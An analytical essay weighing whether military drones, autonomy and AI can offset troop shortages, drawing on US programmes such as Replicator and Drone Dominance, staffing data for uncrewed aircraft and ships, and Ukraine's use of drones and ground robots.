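# Will military AI and autonomy reduce the importance of troop numbers?

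## The case that machines can make up for missing soldiers

An uncrewed system is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no person aboard. Often someone steers it remotely. It is autonomous if it carries out some or all of its task without anyone steering it, usually because software finds the route or recognises the target. Militaries have owned uncrewed systems for decades, but for most of that time they had few and paid a great deal for each. That changed in the 2020s, most visibly in the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both armies use first-person-view (FPV) drones in very large numbers. An FPV drone is a small, usually single-use aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from its camera.

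In the same years, several armies recruited fewer soldiers than they wanted, and some officials, analysts and company founders now argue that machines can make up the difference. A modest version of the argument is that cheap machines can do the work of costly ships, aircraft and tanks. A much bolder version is that they can do the work of soldiers, and evidence for the modest version does not necessarily support it.

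### What troop numbers are for

An army needs many soldiers partly because someone has to occupy each trench, town or river crossing day and night, or the enemy can take it. It also needs replacements for the dead and wounded, because without them it shrinks until its line has gaps. Soldiers also tire, and an army that keeps one brigade at the front while another rests and another trains needs three brigades to fill one brigade's share of the line.

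Military writers discuss this question in terms of "mass", the quantity of combat power a force can bring to bear. An essay from the Hoover Institution traces the idea from Thucydides, who saw it largely as the number of men a city could gather and sustain, to Carl von Clausewitz, who stressed concentrating them at the decisive point. US doctrine now defines mass as concentrating "the effects of combat power" at the right place and time, and those effects need not come from people. Writers can count mass in people, in platforms such as ships and tanks, or in munitions. Much of the disagreement about drones comes from writers using different units without saying so.

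A machine could lower the need for people by three routes:

- **Fewer people per task.** A cargo robot makes a supply run that used to take a driver and a guard.
- **Fewer casualties per task.** The enemy hits the robot, and the driver lives.
- **More effect per person.** The same squad, given drones, watches a longer stretch of front or destroys more vehicles.

Suppose a hypothetical army holds 100 posts for a year, with six soldiers in each post and three shifts so that units can rest. That takes 1,800 soldiers. If each post loses two soldiers a month, the army also needs 2,400 replacements, for a total of 4,200 people. Halving the crew of each post, with losses unchanged, lowers the total to 3,300. Halving the losses instead lowers it to 3,000. If drones let each post cover twice the front, so that 50 posts are enough, the total falls to 2,100. This saving is the largest but also the least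 reliable, because each post has to be able to hold the extra ground as well as watch it. All three savings shrink if the machines need crews further back.

### Replicator

The best-known official version of the case dates from 28 August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative. She said China's biggest military advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon to produce thousands of autonomous weapon systems to counter China* (2023) mistakenly presents those words as a list of what the United States would buy. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), an account of her follow-up speech nine days later, describes China's advantage with nearly the same list.

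Her remedy was to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, in several domains such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. "Attritable" is Pentagon jargon for cheap enough for commanders to accept losing. At a Brookings panel on Replicator (2025), the moderator explained it as not having to worry about everything coming home. Hicks touched on all three routes in the follow-up speech, saying the systems would help a defender stop a larger aggressor, "put fewer people in the line of fire", and do without long maintenance tails. So her argument was partly about people from the start, though she proposed buying platforms and munitions.

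A year later, Hicks said in a speech reported by the Department of Defense that the initiative was still "on track" to meet its goal by the end of August 2025. When the deadline came, the public evidence pointed to a much smaller number. T.S. Allen, who had directed this part of Replicator until early that summer, said his team had supplied hundreds of drones, with thousands more on contract. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* noted that this was below the goal and that the Pentagon would not give a figure.

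In June 2026 Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, published *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history of Replicator. They put the programme's cost at about $1 billion over two years and blame part of the difficulty on Congress, which passed one defence budget six months late and the next not at all. They write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough in time, since both left the Pentagon in January 2025. The admission carries some weight because they are defending their own programme. They describe Replicator as a way to buy weapons faster in the face of China's build-up and to show that the Pentagon's purchasing system could move at all. They do not present it as an answer to a shortage of soldiers, and they add that Hicks never thought large numbers of cheap drones would be enough on their own to defeat Chinese aggression.

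### Drone Dominance and the new command

The Trump administration took up the same idea with smaller and cheaper weapons. Its Drone Dominance programme buys one-way attack drones, mostly FPVs, through a series of competitions called Gauntlets. According to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, the original plan was to buy about 340,000 drones over two years for $1 billion. The price would fall from $5,000 each for the first 30,000 to $2,300 each in the last round.

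The planned number of drones has since fallen, and the target price has risen. In Senate testimony early in 2026, the Pentagon official Owen West (2026) said the aim was more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. By June the Pentagon was giving a target price of roughly $3,000 and said it had ordered 30,000 drones, though the programme's website listed 20,000 at the time, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

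Deliveries have been slower still. Companies were supposed to supply half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By 25 August 2026, more than five months on, the military had received 13,440 of the 22,320 it had ordered, about 60%, and only three of eleven companies had finished, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). The Pentagon has not slowed its buying in response. After the second Gauntlet, it planned to order about 60,000 more, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

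The stated purpose behind these figures is to give every squad attack drones, so they don't represent a separate robot army. A squad with these drones can hit targets that it once had to leave to artillery or aircraft, so each soldier can do more, but the squad stays the same size.

On 30 September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over equipment and careers that the Army or Navy has. The command does not exist yet and needs legislation. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November gives the Pentagon until 7 January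 2027 to choose a commander and until 1 October 2027 to have the command operating.

Hegseth called the preparatory team Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which, as he told it, an outnumbered English army beat the French with a new weapon, the longbow. His comparison is about as plain a claim as any official has made that technology can beat larger numbers of troops. It is an awkward example, because France won the war in the end, as Vincent points out, and every longbow needed an archer. The weapon made English soldiers more dangerous but did not replace them. The command's approved mission also fits the idea of strengthening soldiers better than the idea of replacing them. It concerns cheap uncrewed systems, quick adaptation and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do on each engagement. It does not mention needing fewer personnel, and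 Hegseth's plan creates new military occupations for people who will work with the machines.

### Precise mass

Two lines of argument, both older than these programmes, support them. One comes from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who served in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024 and helped shape Replicator. He uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap, accurate uncrewed systems and missiles.

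For decades, accuracy was expensive because a military needed satellites and aircraft to find the target, a bomber or submarine to get within range, a guided munition to hit it, and highly trained people to make the parts work together. The United States could afford this and most rivals could not, so it chose a smaller but better arsenal. Commercial manufacturing, satellite services and AI then made guidance cheap. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) gives the example of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. Defenders shoot most of them down, but even a 10 or 20% success rate makes them worth the money, because the missile that stops a Shahed often costs many times more than the drone. On this argument, a military that has only high-end weapons will run out of them before its opponent runs out of cheap ones.

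Precise mass will "complement rather than fully substitute for" what the United States already has, they write. They are referring to submarines, stealth aircraft and expensive missiles, not soldiers. Cheap drones overwhelm the defences, and a stealthy weapon then destroys the main target.

The US Navy had 291 ships in May 2026, against a legal target of 355, and the large shipyards are full for years. Horowitz (2026), in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*, proposes autonomous warships small enough for yacht yards to build. An earlier programme required its robot ship to be able to carry a crew as well, and the beds, kitchens and air conditioning helped push the cost of the first vessel to $500 million. The Defiant, a test ship with no provision for a crew, cost about $25 million. That comparison overstates the savings, because the Defiant is far smaller and its price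 leaves out weapons and mission systems. Still, removing the sailors does mean fewer people per task, at least aboard the ship. Horowitz values this mainly because it saves money and makes room for missile tubes. He also concedes that the Navy has yet to show such ships can work reliably against jamming and cyber attack.

### Small, smart and many

T.X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel at the US National Defense University, made a similar case well before the war in Ukraine. *The Future of Warfare* (Hammes, 2014) compared "small, many, smart" weapons with "few and exquisite" ones. The US Air Force had planned to buy 750 F-22 fighters but ended up with 187 because each one cost so much, while a hobbyist had flown a balsa-wood model aircraft across the Atlantic on less than a gallon of fuel. Hammes calculated that the price of one new bomber would buy 4,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the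 price of one attack submarine would buy 17,500 underwater drones. In an interview with the Institute for National Strategic Studies ten years later, he said he thought the trend had held and was surprised by how fast users had adapted. Ukraine, for example, lacked advanced materials and had carpenters build wooden drones that could fly 750 kilometres.

The bomber calculation leaves out the launchers that missiles need. *We Can't Buy Our Way Out* (Hammes, 2025) proposes putting launchers in standard shipping containers on a second-hand merchant ship. This would give the Navy a vessel with 40 Tomahawks for about $130 million, an eighth of the price of a new frigate. Some of these systems also need very few people. A Chinese container launcher that Hammes describes holds four anti-ship missiles and has a crew of four, and the Dutch navy has ordered small missile-carrying ships with crews of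 nine.

Many of Hammes's prices come from the companies that hope to sell the weapons, and he says that some weapons will disappoint and most will cost more than promised. Even if they cost double, much of his argument would hold. But his argument is about aircraft carriers, frigates and F-35s. He expects drones and missiles to take over deep strike and even close air support from crewed aircraft. He says ground forces should try to survive constant observation by digging in under cover or disguising themselves as ordinary traffic, which assumes that the soldiers are still there.

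Think tank work follows the same pattern, and much of it is about naval warfare. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Clark's study for the Hudson Institute, argues that the US Navy can no longer count on dominance and should build "hedges" against a few very demanding scenarios, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *The Navy Needs a 180-Degree Pivot*, an American Enterprise Institute essay, calls for mass-produced autonomous systems in the air and at sea, with software programmers replacing aviators as sailors' main partners. This proposal does address people, but it exchanges one kind of skilled person for another, and the programmers may be no easier to recruit.

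### The companies

Drone makers are among the most vocal advocates of buying more drones, and they gain directly when governments agree. Palmer Luckey co-founded Anduril, which makes some of the cheap missiles and underwater drones that Hammes recommends. He was a guest at Hegseth's speech in September and will co-direct Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare, as Vincent reported. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, owns a drone company that won the second Drone Dominance round, according to Amir (2026), in *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO*. Their financial interest doesn't make their forecasts wrong, but it is a reason to discount them, as with any seller's.

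Company chiefs sometimes make more modest claims about soldiers than the idea of a robot army suggests. Ryan Gury, who runs the drone maker PDW, told Axios that he wants drones able to strike and to gather intelligence "in the hands of every soldier". By that description, PDW would sell more drones to a larger army.

### Munitions and people

The best-developed arguments make a strong case for replacing expensive platforms. Most of these writers do not go on to argue that machines can replace soldiers, though a reader who equates mass with effects could easily conclude that 60,000 drones can substitute for an infantry division. Whether they can depends on the job. A drone that stops a tank has done what an anti-tank team used to do, and a defender who can break up an attack ten kilometres away may need fewer riflemen for the last hundred metres. But an FPV drone is gone once it explodes,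 while holding a post requires a constant presence for months, and munitions cannot search a cellar or take a prisoner.

The Hoover Institution essay is enthusiastic about cheap precision weapons, but it too sees limits to what they can do. Drawing on the analyst Michael Kofman, it argues that drones intensify attrition, the wearing down of an enemy through continuing losses, while manpower, industry and organisation still decide wars. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, calls the faith in uncrewed systems over large numbers of soldiers a Western cultural bias. That may be unfair to Horowitz and Hammes, who are mostly making a point about prices, but it is a reasonable warning to any government that hopes to solve a recruiting problem by buying machines.

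The enemy can also buy the same drones. Cheap, accurate weapons make each soldier on one side more effective and increase casualties on the other, so when both sides have them, both need more replacements. In the invented example above, enemy drones that doubled the losses at each post would raise the army's needs from 4,200 people to 6,600. If the army's own drones then let each post cover twice the front, it would need 3,300. That is still fewer than 4,200, but more than half of the original saving would be lost.

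## How many people uncrewed systems need

The US Air Force has the fullest records of how many people an uncrewed aircraft needs. It has flown armed surveillance drones over war zones since 2001, first the Predator and then the larger Reaper. It counts their work in patrols, each of which keeps one aircraft over an area day and night. *Consolidating the Revolution* (Deptula, 2017) explains that a patrol takes three or four aircraft flying in relay.

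### Who works on a patrol

A patrol first needs a crew near the runway. According to the Department of War, satellite commands from the United States reach the aircraft with a delay that makes take-off and landing risky, so local pilots handle both over a direct radio link. A crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission. The control station has a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator, according to Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*.

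Someone has to fill those seats at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so one seat takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting time for leave or courses. The Air Force assigns far more people than that, with ten pilots and ten sensor operators for each patrol, and uses a ratio of 15 to one for the Global Hawk, a much bigger unarmed surveillance drone. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016) attributes the high ratios to leave, days off, administrative duties and professional education.

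Maintaining drones takes more people than flying them. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) lists 55 maintainers at the launch site, compared with 20 pilots and sensor operators at mission control. It also lists a video crew of 30. Other technicians look after the control stations and data links.

A crew near the front needs guards as well. *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (Watling, 2024) describes a trip with a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit in June 2022. Getting one autonomous camera drone over Russian positions took a convoy and eight people, who drove into no-man's-land, set up a communications array and stayed for several hours. An operator, a technician and a communications specialist ran the drone, and the others protected them. Electronic warfare specialists had surveyed the radio environment beforehand, and image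 analysts studied the pictures afterwards.

Estimates of the total vary, probably because sources differ on whom they count. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 people for a Predator or Reaper patrol and about 260 for a Global Hawk patrol. Creech Air Force Base's *Top 10 RPA myths busted* gives nearly 200 airmen per patrol, in answer to the "myth" that these aircraft need less manpower.

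About 160 of the 260 people behind a Global Hawk patrol were imagery analysts. Watling writes that drones at first seemed to reduce the number of people needed, but their users then noticed that an aircraft watching one spot could also photograph a much wider area and pick up radio signals. People had to analyze this extra material. Much of the growth in staff therefore came from getting more intelligence out of each flight, rather than from needing more people for the same job.

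### A formula for the total

A simple formula separates the parts:

**N = S × (c × r / k + m)**

N is the total number of people and S the number of systems operating at once. Each crew has c seats, and each seat takes r people to fill around the clock. The span of control, k, is the number of systems one crew can direct at once. The support staff per system, m, includes everyone else, from mechanics to analysts.

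Take an illustrative unit with ten systems, two seats per crew, five people per seat and 15 support staff per system. If each crew directs one machine, the unit needs 10 × (10 + 15) = 250 people. If each crew directs ten machines, it needs 10 × (1 + 15) = 160. A tenfold gain in span of control therefore saves 36%. Even a perfect autopilot that needed no crew at all would leave 150 people. The total falls much further when automation cuts the support staff too:

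| Machines per crew (k) | Support staff per system (m) | Total people | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 250 | none |
| 10 | 15 | 160 | 36% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 175 | 30% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 85 | 66% |
| 10 | 3 | 40 | 84% |

The real patrols depended even more on support. If 20 of the 170 people behind a Predator were pilots and sensor operators, m was about 150, and letting each crew fly ten aircraft would have saved only 18 people, or 11%. For the Global Hawk, halving the number of imagery analysts would have saved 80 people, compared with about 30 from removing every pilot and sensor operator.

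These figures don't apply to all drones. The smallest ones need hardly any support. Norton found that Air Force personnel operated hand-launched drones as a secondary duty, so the drones added no posts to their units. The Army's Gray Eagle, which is closely related to the Predator, takes off and lands automatically, so it needs fewer launch and recovery operators. A company with 10 to 12 Gray Eagles had about 128 soldiers, including maintainers. At three or four aircraft to a patrol, that is 32 to 51 people per patrol. This understates the Army's needs, because its companies had no built-in relief for year-round work and often relied on analysts in the United States, but it does suggest that a patrol doesn't always need 170 people.

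The Air Force also struggled to staff its drones. Deptula writes that when the Pentagon demanded more patrols in 2008, the Air Force moved instructors into combat flying, which cut the supply of new pilots. *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Air Force was short of drone pilots and sensor operators from 2016 onwards. A particular worry was losing sensor operators to well-paid private-sector jobs. By May 2024, Air Force officials said they had enough people.

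### Drones against crewed aircraft

A crewed aircraft could need more than 170 people to do the same work. Norton notes that an AC-130H gunship carried 14 people and the JSTARS, a radar surveillance plane, between 21 and 34. At the drone ratio of ten people per seat, keeping one JSTARS permanently in the air would take 210 to 340 aircrew, compared with 20 for a Reaper. No air force would try this, and part of the gap exists because many of the people aboard a JSTARS work at radar consoles, doing jobs that a drone leaves to people on the ground who aren't counted in the 20. But the comparison shows how much long flights with relief crews on the ground can reduce the number of people needed.

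The aircraft can also stay overseas while their crews stay at home. Deptula reckons that this gets three times the combat power from the same number of aircraft, because they don't spend most of their time at home between deployments.

Cost per flying hour is a rough substitute for a headcount. The Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* found that the Global Hawk drone's recurring costs per flying hour were 38% lower than those of the Navy's crewed P-8 patrol aircraft. The gap shrinks to 17% when the price of the aircraft is included, because the Budget Office expects each Global Hawk to have a shorter life. Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021) quotes the same study's loss figures, which were 23 Global Hawks per million flying hours and no P-8s.

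So uncrewed aircraft probably give more hours of surveillance per person, but the drone force still became large because commanders wanted far more surveillance once they could get it. In 2001 the Pentagon had 90 uncrewed aircraft and expected 290 by 2010. It ended 2010 with more than 7,000, according to Deptula, though the vast majority were small. In the formula, m and c may fall per hour of coverage while S grows enough to cancel out the saving in people.

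### Small crews at sea

The US Navy designed its Littoral Combat Ship, a fast warship for coastal waters, to sail with a small crew rather than none. The planned core crew was 40. Another 23 people for aircraft and about 15 for mission equipment brought the total to 78, the GAO reported in 2010. A frigate carried about 170.

The plan ran into trouble on the ship's first long deployment, to Singapore in 2013. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) reports that the Navy had raised the core crew to 50 because it already knew about fatigue. The sailors still averaged only about six hours of sleep a day, against a Navy standard of eight, and relied on contractors and the mission crew for help with their jobs. The Navy also planned to rotate three crews between two ships, so a core crew of 50 at sea would require 75 people per ship. GAO put the yearly cost per ship at $79 million, compared with $54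 million for a frigate and $88 million for a destroyer with a crew of about 250. The Defense Department objected that costs for such different ships are not comparable.

*The Unplanned Costs of an Unmanned Fleet* (Panter and Falcone, 2021) reports that the core crew grew by 25% and the number of shore-support personnel tripled. "Manning was not reduced, just transposed," Panter and Falcone conclude. Falcone knew the problem first-hand as chief engineer on one of the ships at the time, but the conclusion is a little too strong. Even with the extra ten sailors, the ship carried about half as many people as a frigate, and we can't tell whether the total rose or fell without knowing how many people worked ashore before their number tripled.

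Their warning about fully uncrewed ships is harder to answer. Contractors can fly out to a crewed ship and live aboard while they repair it, but an uncrewed ship has to return to port or find a support vessel, which needs its own crew. An uncrewed ship also has no sailors to fight a fire or patch a leaking pipe when the automatic system fails. Enemy damage makes this worse because it can knock out the backup as well.

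Minehunting is a better case for removing people. In April 2025 a shipyard delivered the Navy's first three production uncrewed minehunting craft, and nine more were on order. The Cipher Brief's *Charting a Path for an Unmanned U.S. Navy Fleet* reports that ships with crews of more than 80 and minesweeping helicopters previously did this work, and that the Navy is retiring both. Uncrewed craft keep sailors out of the minefield, but the reduction in total personnel is less certain because people still have to launch, direct and repair the craft. If the craft work from a Littoral Combat Ship with 50 core crew, 23 aviation staff and 15 mission specialists, that ship carries 88 people, about as many as before. The craft may cover more water, though, and running them from shore could require fewer people.

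The same kind of underestimate occurred with the RQ-21 Blackjack, a small Marine Corps drone. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2018) found that units had deployed with two to three times the people that headquarters expected, and the official requirement later rose from 9 to 18 people per detachment. Department of the Navy rules added to this burden by holding the Blackjack to maintenance standards written for larger aircraft. Changing the rules might reduce m without new technology.

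When automation does free people, the Navy often gives them other work. Daniel Vardiman, a naval officer writing for the Atlantic Council, gives the example of the destroyer's five-inch gun, which took 15 to 27 sailors in the Second World War and takes six now. A destroyer of that period had 329 people aboard, and a modern one still has between 300 and 400, because the Navy added jobs such as missile defence and firing cruise missiles. The modern ship can do far more with a crew of about the same size, but that doesn't help a navy that is short of sailors.

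### The squad with a robot

Watling, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argues most directly against expecting armies to shrink. He starts with a hypothetical infantry squad of 12, divided into three fire teams. Two assault the enemy position while the third supports them with a machine gun. He then adds a surveillance drone and a small tracked robot that carries a machine gun and sensors.

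The two assault teams stay as they are, because the robot can't storm a trench, climb into a building or deal with prisoners. The robot can take over the machine gun, and in tests it has shot better than a human gunner. But Watling has watched such machines keep firing at targets they had already killed, and get stuck at a farm gate, so one soldier has to mind the robot. That soldier needs a companion in case of injury. The drone operator, wearing goggles, can't see what is happening nearby and shouldn't be alone either. These soldiers bring the third team nearly back to its old size.

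The arithmetic is less certain than the conclusion suggests, because one companion could perhaps guard both operators, saving one soldier out of 12. Watling accepts that an army could save more soldiers by grouping the machines together. Two people could oversee the firing of a whole platoon of robotic anti-tank missiles. They would still need others to keep watch while they slept, mechanics for the vehicles and electronics, software specialists, and a recovery vehicle with its own crew, because a robot that sinks into soft ground is too heavy to lift. He also expects enemy drones to increase the number of people needed, since an army that faces them needs more air defence and electronic warfare specialists.

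In terms of the formula, he argues that k can rise but m rises with it. His argument is convincing for the machines he describes but weaker as a general rule, because much of it rests on faults that engineers may fix, such as poor navigation. The need to sleep, stand guard and repair damage is harder to remove.

### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay reach a similar position from economics in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), published in *International Security*. When a good gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat machine learning as a way to make prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgment that prediction needs.

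Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, in The National Interest, uses an umbrella to illustrate the difference between prediction and judgment. An AI can estimate the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether getting wet is worse than carrying the umbrella. Similarly, a military AI might estimate an 80% chance that a truck is carrying soldiers, but whether to fire depends on who else might be inside, what the attack would achieve and how much risk the commander will accept. Companies can often settle such questions in advance and gather plenty of data from ordinary business. Militaries have fewer chances to do either in war, partly because the enemy hides and deceives. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect that relying more on AI will make people more important in war.

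People can become more important without an army needing more of them. It might need a few excellent commanders and analysts where it once needed many average ones. The argument does imply a limit on k wherever a person must weigh each strike, and it gives a reason to expect new work in collecting and checking data. Hegseth's plan for new military occupations fits that expectation. But the paper predates much of the recent progress in AI. Current models can also plan and compare options, so the line between prediction and judgment is less clear than it was in 2022.

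### What newer automation changes

The biggest improvement has been in how many vehicles one person can control. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, by Robert Tollast, reports that a 2007 study predicted one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, and that the figure today can be 100. It adds that Ukraine has not used swarms on any meaningful scale.

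Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, already assigns up to five heavy bombers to one pilot, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. Software flies each bomber to its target, which may be more than 25 minutes away, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike. If a machine needs a person for a tenth of its mission, that person can handle at most ten machines, and only if the machines need help at different times. Jamming or an ambush could make all of them need help at once.

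The US Air Force's special operations command has had one pilot and one sensor operator run three Reapers for about 30 minutes, according to SOFX. Other projects are further from routine use. The Ukrainian company Swarmer wants to put hundreds of drones in one swarm, Defense One (2025) reports. RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026) describes work to let one pilot control several interceptors at once.

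These advances raise k, but the rest of the crew remains. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* argues that one-to-many control would let small teams direct many machines from protected positions, which should also reduce the number of people near the front. Tollast points out that each operator still depends on drivers, bomb assemblers and specialists in communications and electronic warfare. An officer in a Ukrainian drone brigade told Euromaidan Press' source that launching drones automatically from ground robots increases the number of people needed.

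Automated final guidance may save more personnel. With this software, a pilot selects the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, which makes such software, says it makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective. He has a commercial interest in that estimate, but even a twofold gain would let a unit do the same damage with half as many drones, which would halve S. In the example above, the total would fall from 250 to 125, a bigger saving than the one from a tenfold gain in span of control. A commander might well keep all 250 people instead and destroy twice as many targets.

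Automated image analysis cuts m, the largest term for the big surveillance drones. Watling says it has already reduced the number of people each Reaper needs, though he gives no figure and says the results still take more people to work on than those of earlier aerial reconnaissance. In Ukraine, software from Farsight Vision saves planners time by turning drone footage into 3D maps and predicting where pilots will lose their radio link.

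The boldest official forecast is for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. A spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*New CCA Unit at Beale Won't Be 'Schoolhouse' to Teach Pilots*) that the first unit will need "an order of magnitude" fewer people than a traditional drone squadron. Fighter pilots must fly often to keep up their skills, and every flight creates work for mechanics. The new aircraft can stay parked and ready for most of the year. That would cut both m and the number of systems in the air, but only in peacetime. In a war the jets would have to fly, and people would have to fuel, arm and repair them.

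## Drones, robots and infantry in the Russia–Ukraine war

Ukraine has about a million people in its armed forces but few infantry at the front. Axe (2025), in *Terrified & Alone, Ukraine's Few Infantry Mostly Spot Targets for Drones*, put the shortage at about 100,000 trained infantry across some 130 combat brigades. The analysts Rob Lee and Michael Kofman, who had recently visited Ukraine, reported as few as six infantry per kilometre in some sectors, where an army would normally put a battalion of several hundred.

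By February 2026 some sectors were thinner still, with at most 12 fighters holding five to ten kilometres, or one or two per kilometre, according to *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026). Front-line units often had 50 to 60% of their authorised personnel, and some had 30%. The lowest figures come from the worst-off units, so they are not an average for the whole line.

Absences are a large part of Ukraine's troop shortage. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in January 2026 that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave, and analysts put the army's total shortfall at 300,000. The American Prospect describes a vicious circle in which commanders keep soldiers at the front for months because they fear the soldiers will disappear once they leave. Ukraine's military ombudsman found that soldiers become apathetic and ineffective after 40 days at the front, and the commander-in-chief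 has ordered a limit of 60 days.

Ukraine may also be able to ease its troop shortage without relying on more machines. Kevliuk, Favorska and Zagorodnyuk (2026) argue in *Rethinking Ukraine's Manpower Challenge* that the country still has enough people of military age and that the problem is how it recruits, trains and uses them. The 3rd Assault Brigade attracts several hundred volunteers a month under the same national rules as other brigades, although some of them transfer from other units, which lose those soldiers.

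### Plans to replace soldiers

Brigadier General Andriy Biletsky commands the Third Army Corps, one of Ukraine's best-regarded formations. He calls the gradual replacement of infantry with ground robots the next "revolution" in warfare. His corps wants to replace about a third of its front-line troops with robots by the end of 2026, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a September Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) notes that this is one corps's ambition, not a national target.

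The deadline is weeks away, and the newest figures measure tasks rather than people. In November a battalion commander estimated that robots handled about 80% of the corps's front-line logistics (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*, 2026). A corps could reach that figure without taking any soldiers out of the trenches, so we can't use it to judge how close Biletsky is to his target of one third.

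President Volodymyr Zelensky's government has a larger plan, for at least 50,000 ground robots in 2026. Шподарева's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes the plan as a way to offset part of Russia's advantage in numbers and reduce losses. By July the defence procurement agency had contracted for more than 22,000 robots, according to *Тисячі роботизованих комплексів уже в підрозділах* (2026) in the government newspaper Урядовий кур’єр. That was almost double the total for 2025 (Delo.ua, *Закупівлі зросли майже вдвічі*, 2026) but less than half of the target.

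Griessel (2026), in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*, reports that a large fleet of robots is hard to operate because manufacturers build to different standards. A brigade with five kinds of robot probably needs more mechanics and spare parts than a brigade with a single kind.

### Drones and their crews

Drones now cause more than 80% of casualties on both sides, according to The American Prospect. Figures like this need care because drones usually film their own hits, while mines and shells do not, so any count based on video will overstate the share caused by drones. In October 2026, Ukraine's General Staff claimed more than 54,000 Russians killed and wounded. The military's DELTA data system had visual confirmation for about 41,000 of them, according to *Russia Is Losing More Troops Than It Recruits* by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. If both numbers are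 right, about a quarter of the losses have no visual record. Video-based counts also attribute casualties to the drone alone when a minefield has forced a Russian unit onto the road where the drone finds it.

The American Prospect reports that it takes a team of three or four trained soldiers to get one FPV drone into position to hit someone. These teams work a few kilometres behind the infantry, but in some sectors more of them die than infantry soldiers. The article concludes that, until machines are truly autonomous, drone tactics "simply move manpower around".

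A drone crew can hit targets along a wide stretch of front, day after day, so each soldier in it has more effect than a rifleman in a trench. Drones used to spot targets for the infantry, but according to Lee and Kofman, the infantry now mostly spot targets for the drones. Ukraine still needs soldiers in its forward posts, but it can leave wider gaps between them.

### Supply runs

Ground robots come closer to replacing people, mostly by carrying things. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, explains why the army needs them. Trucks can reach distribution points in the rear, but from there ammunition, water and batteries go forward by pickup, then by motorcycle, then on a soldier's back, across ground that Russian drones watch constantly. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions.

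Ukrainian robots made 7,511 supply and evacuation runs in January 2026, 25,136 in August and, according to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), 31,398 in October. The October total is about 1,000 runs a day, or slightly less than one for each kilometre of the 1,200-kilometre front. Units earn points for verified runs, so part of the growth may come from better record-keeping.

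In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2% are combat. Its robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. The brigade says robots now evacuate all its wounded and dead from the battlefield.

This work saves lives by sparing people one of the most dangerous journeys at the front. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh brought him back, and no commander would have sent that many rescue teams.

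Supply robots don't replace the soldiers in the trench, who still have to keep watch, sleep in turns and fight. The robots free some of the people who used to carry supplies, but they still need crews, even when they steer themselves. In November, a National Guard unit's robot drove itself almost 20 kilometres along a route that soldiers had scanned with a laser, while its crew watched for mines and Russian drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*).

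Kevliuk and colleagues report that Ukrainian officials think robots could cut losses by about 30%. The invented army of 4,200 in the first section would then need 720 fewer replacements a year, but it would still need all 1,800 soldiers at its posts.

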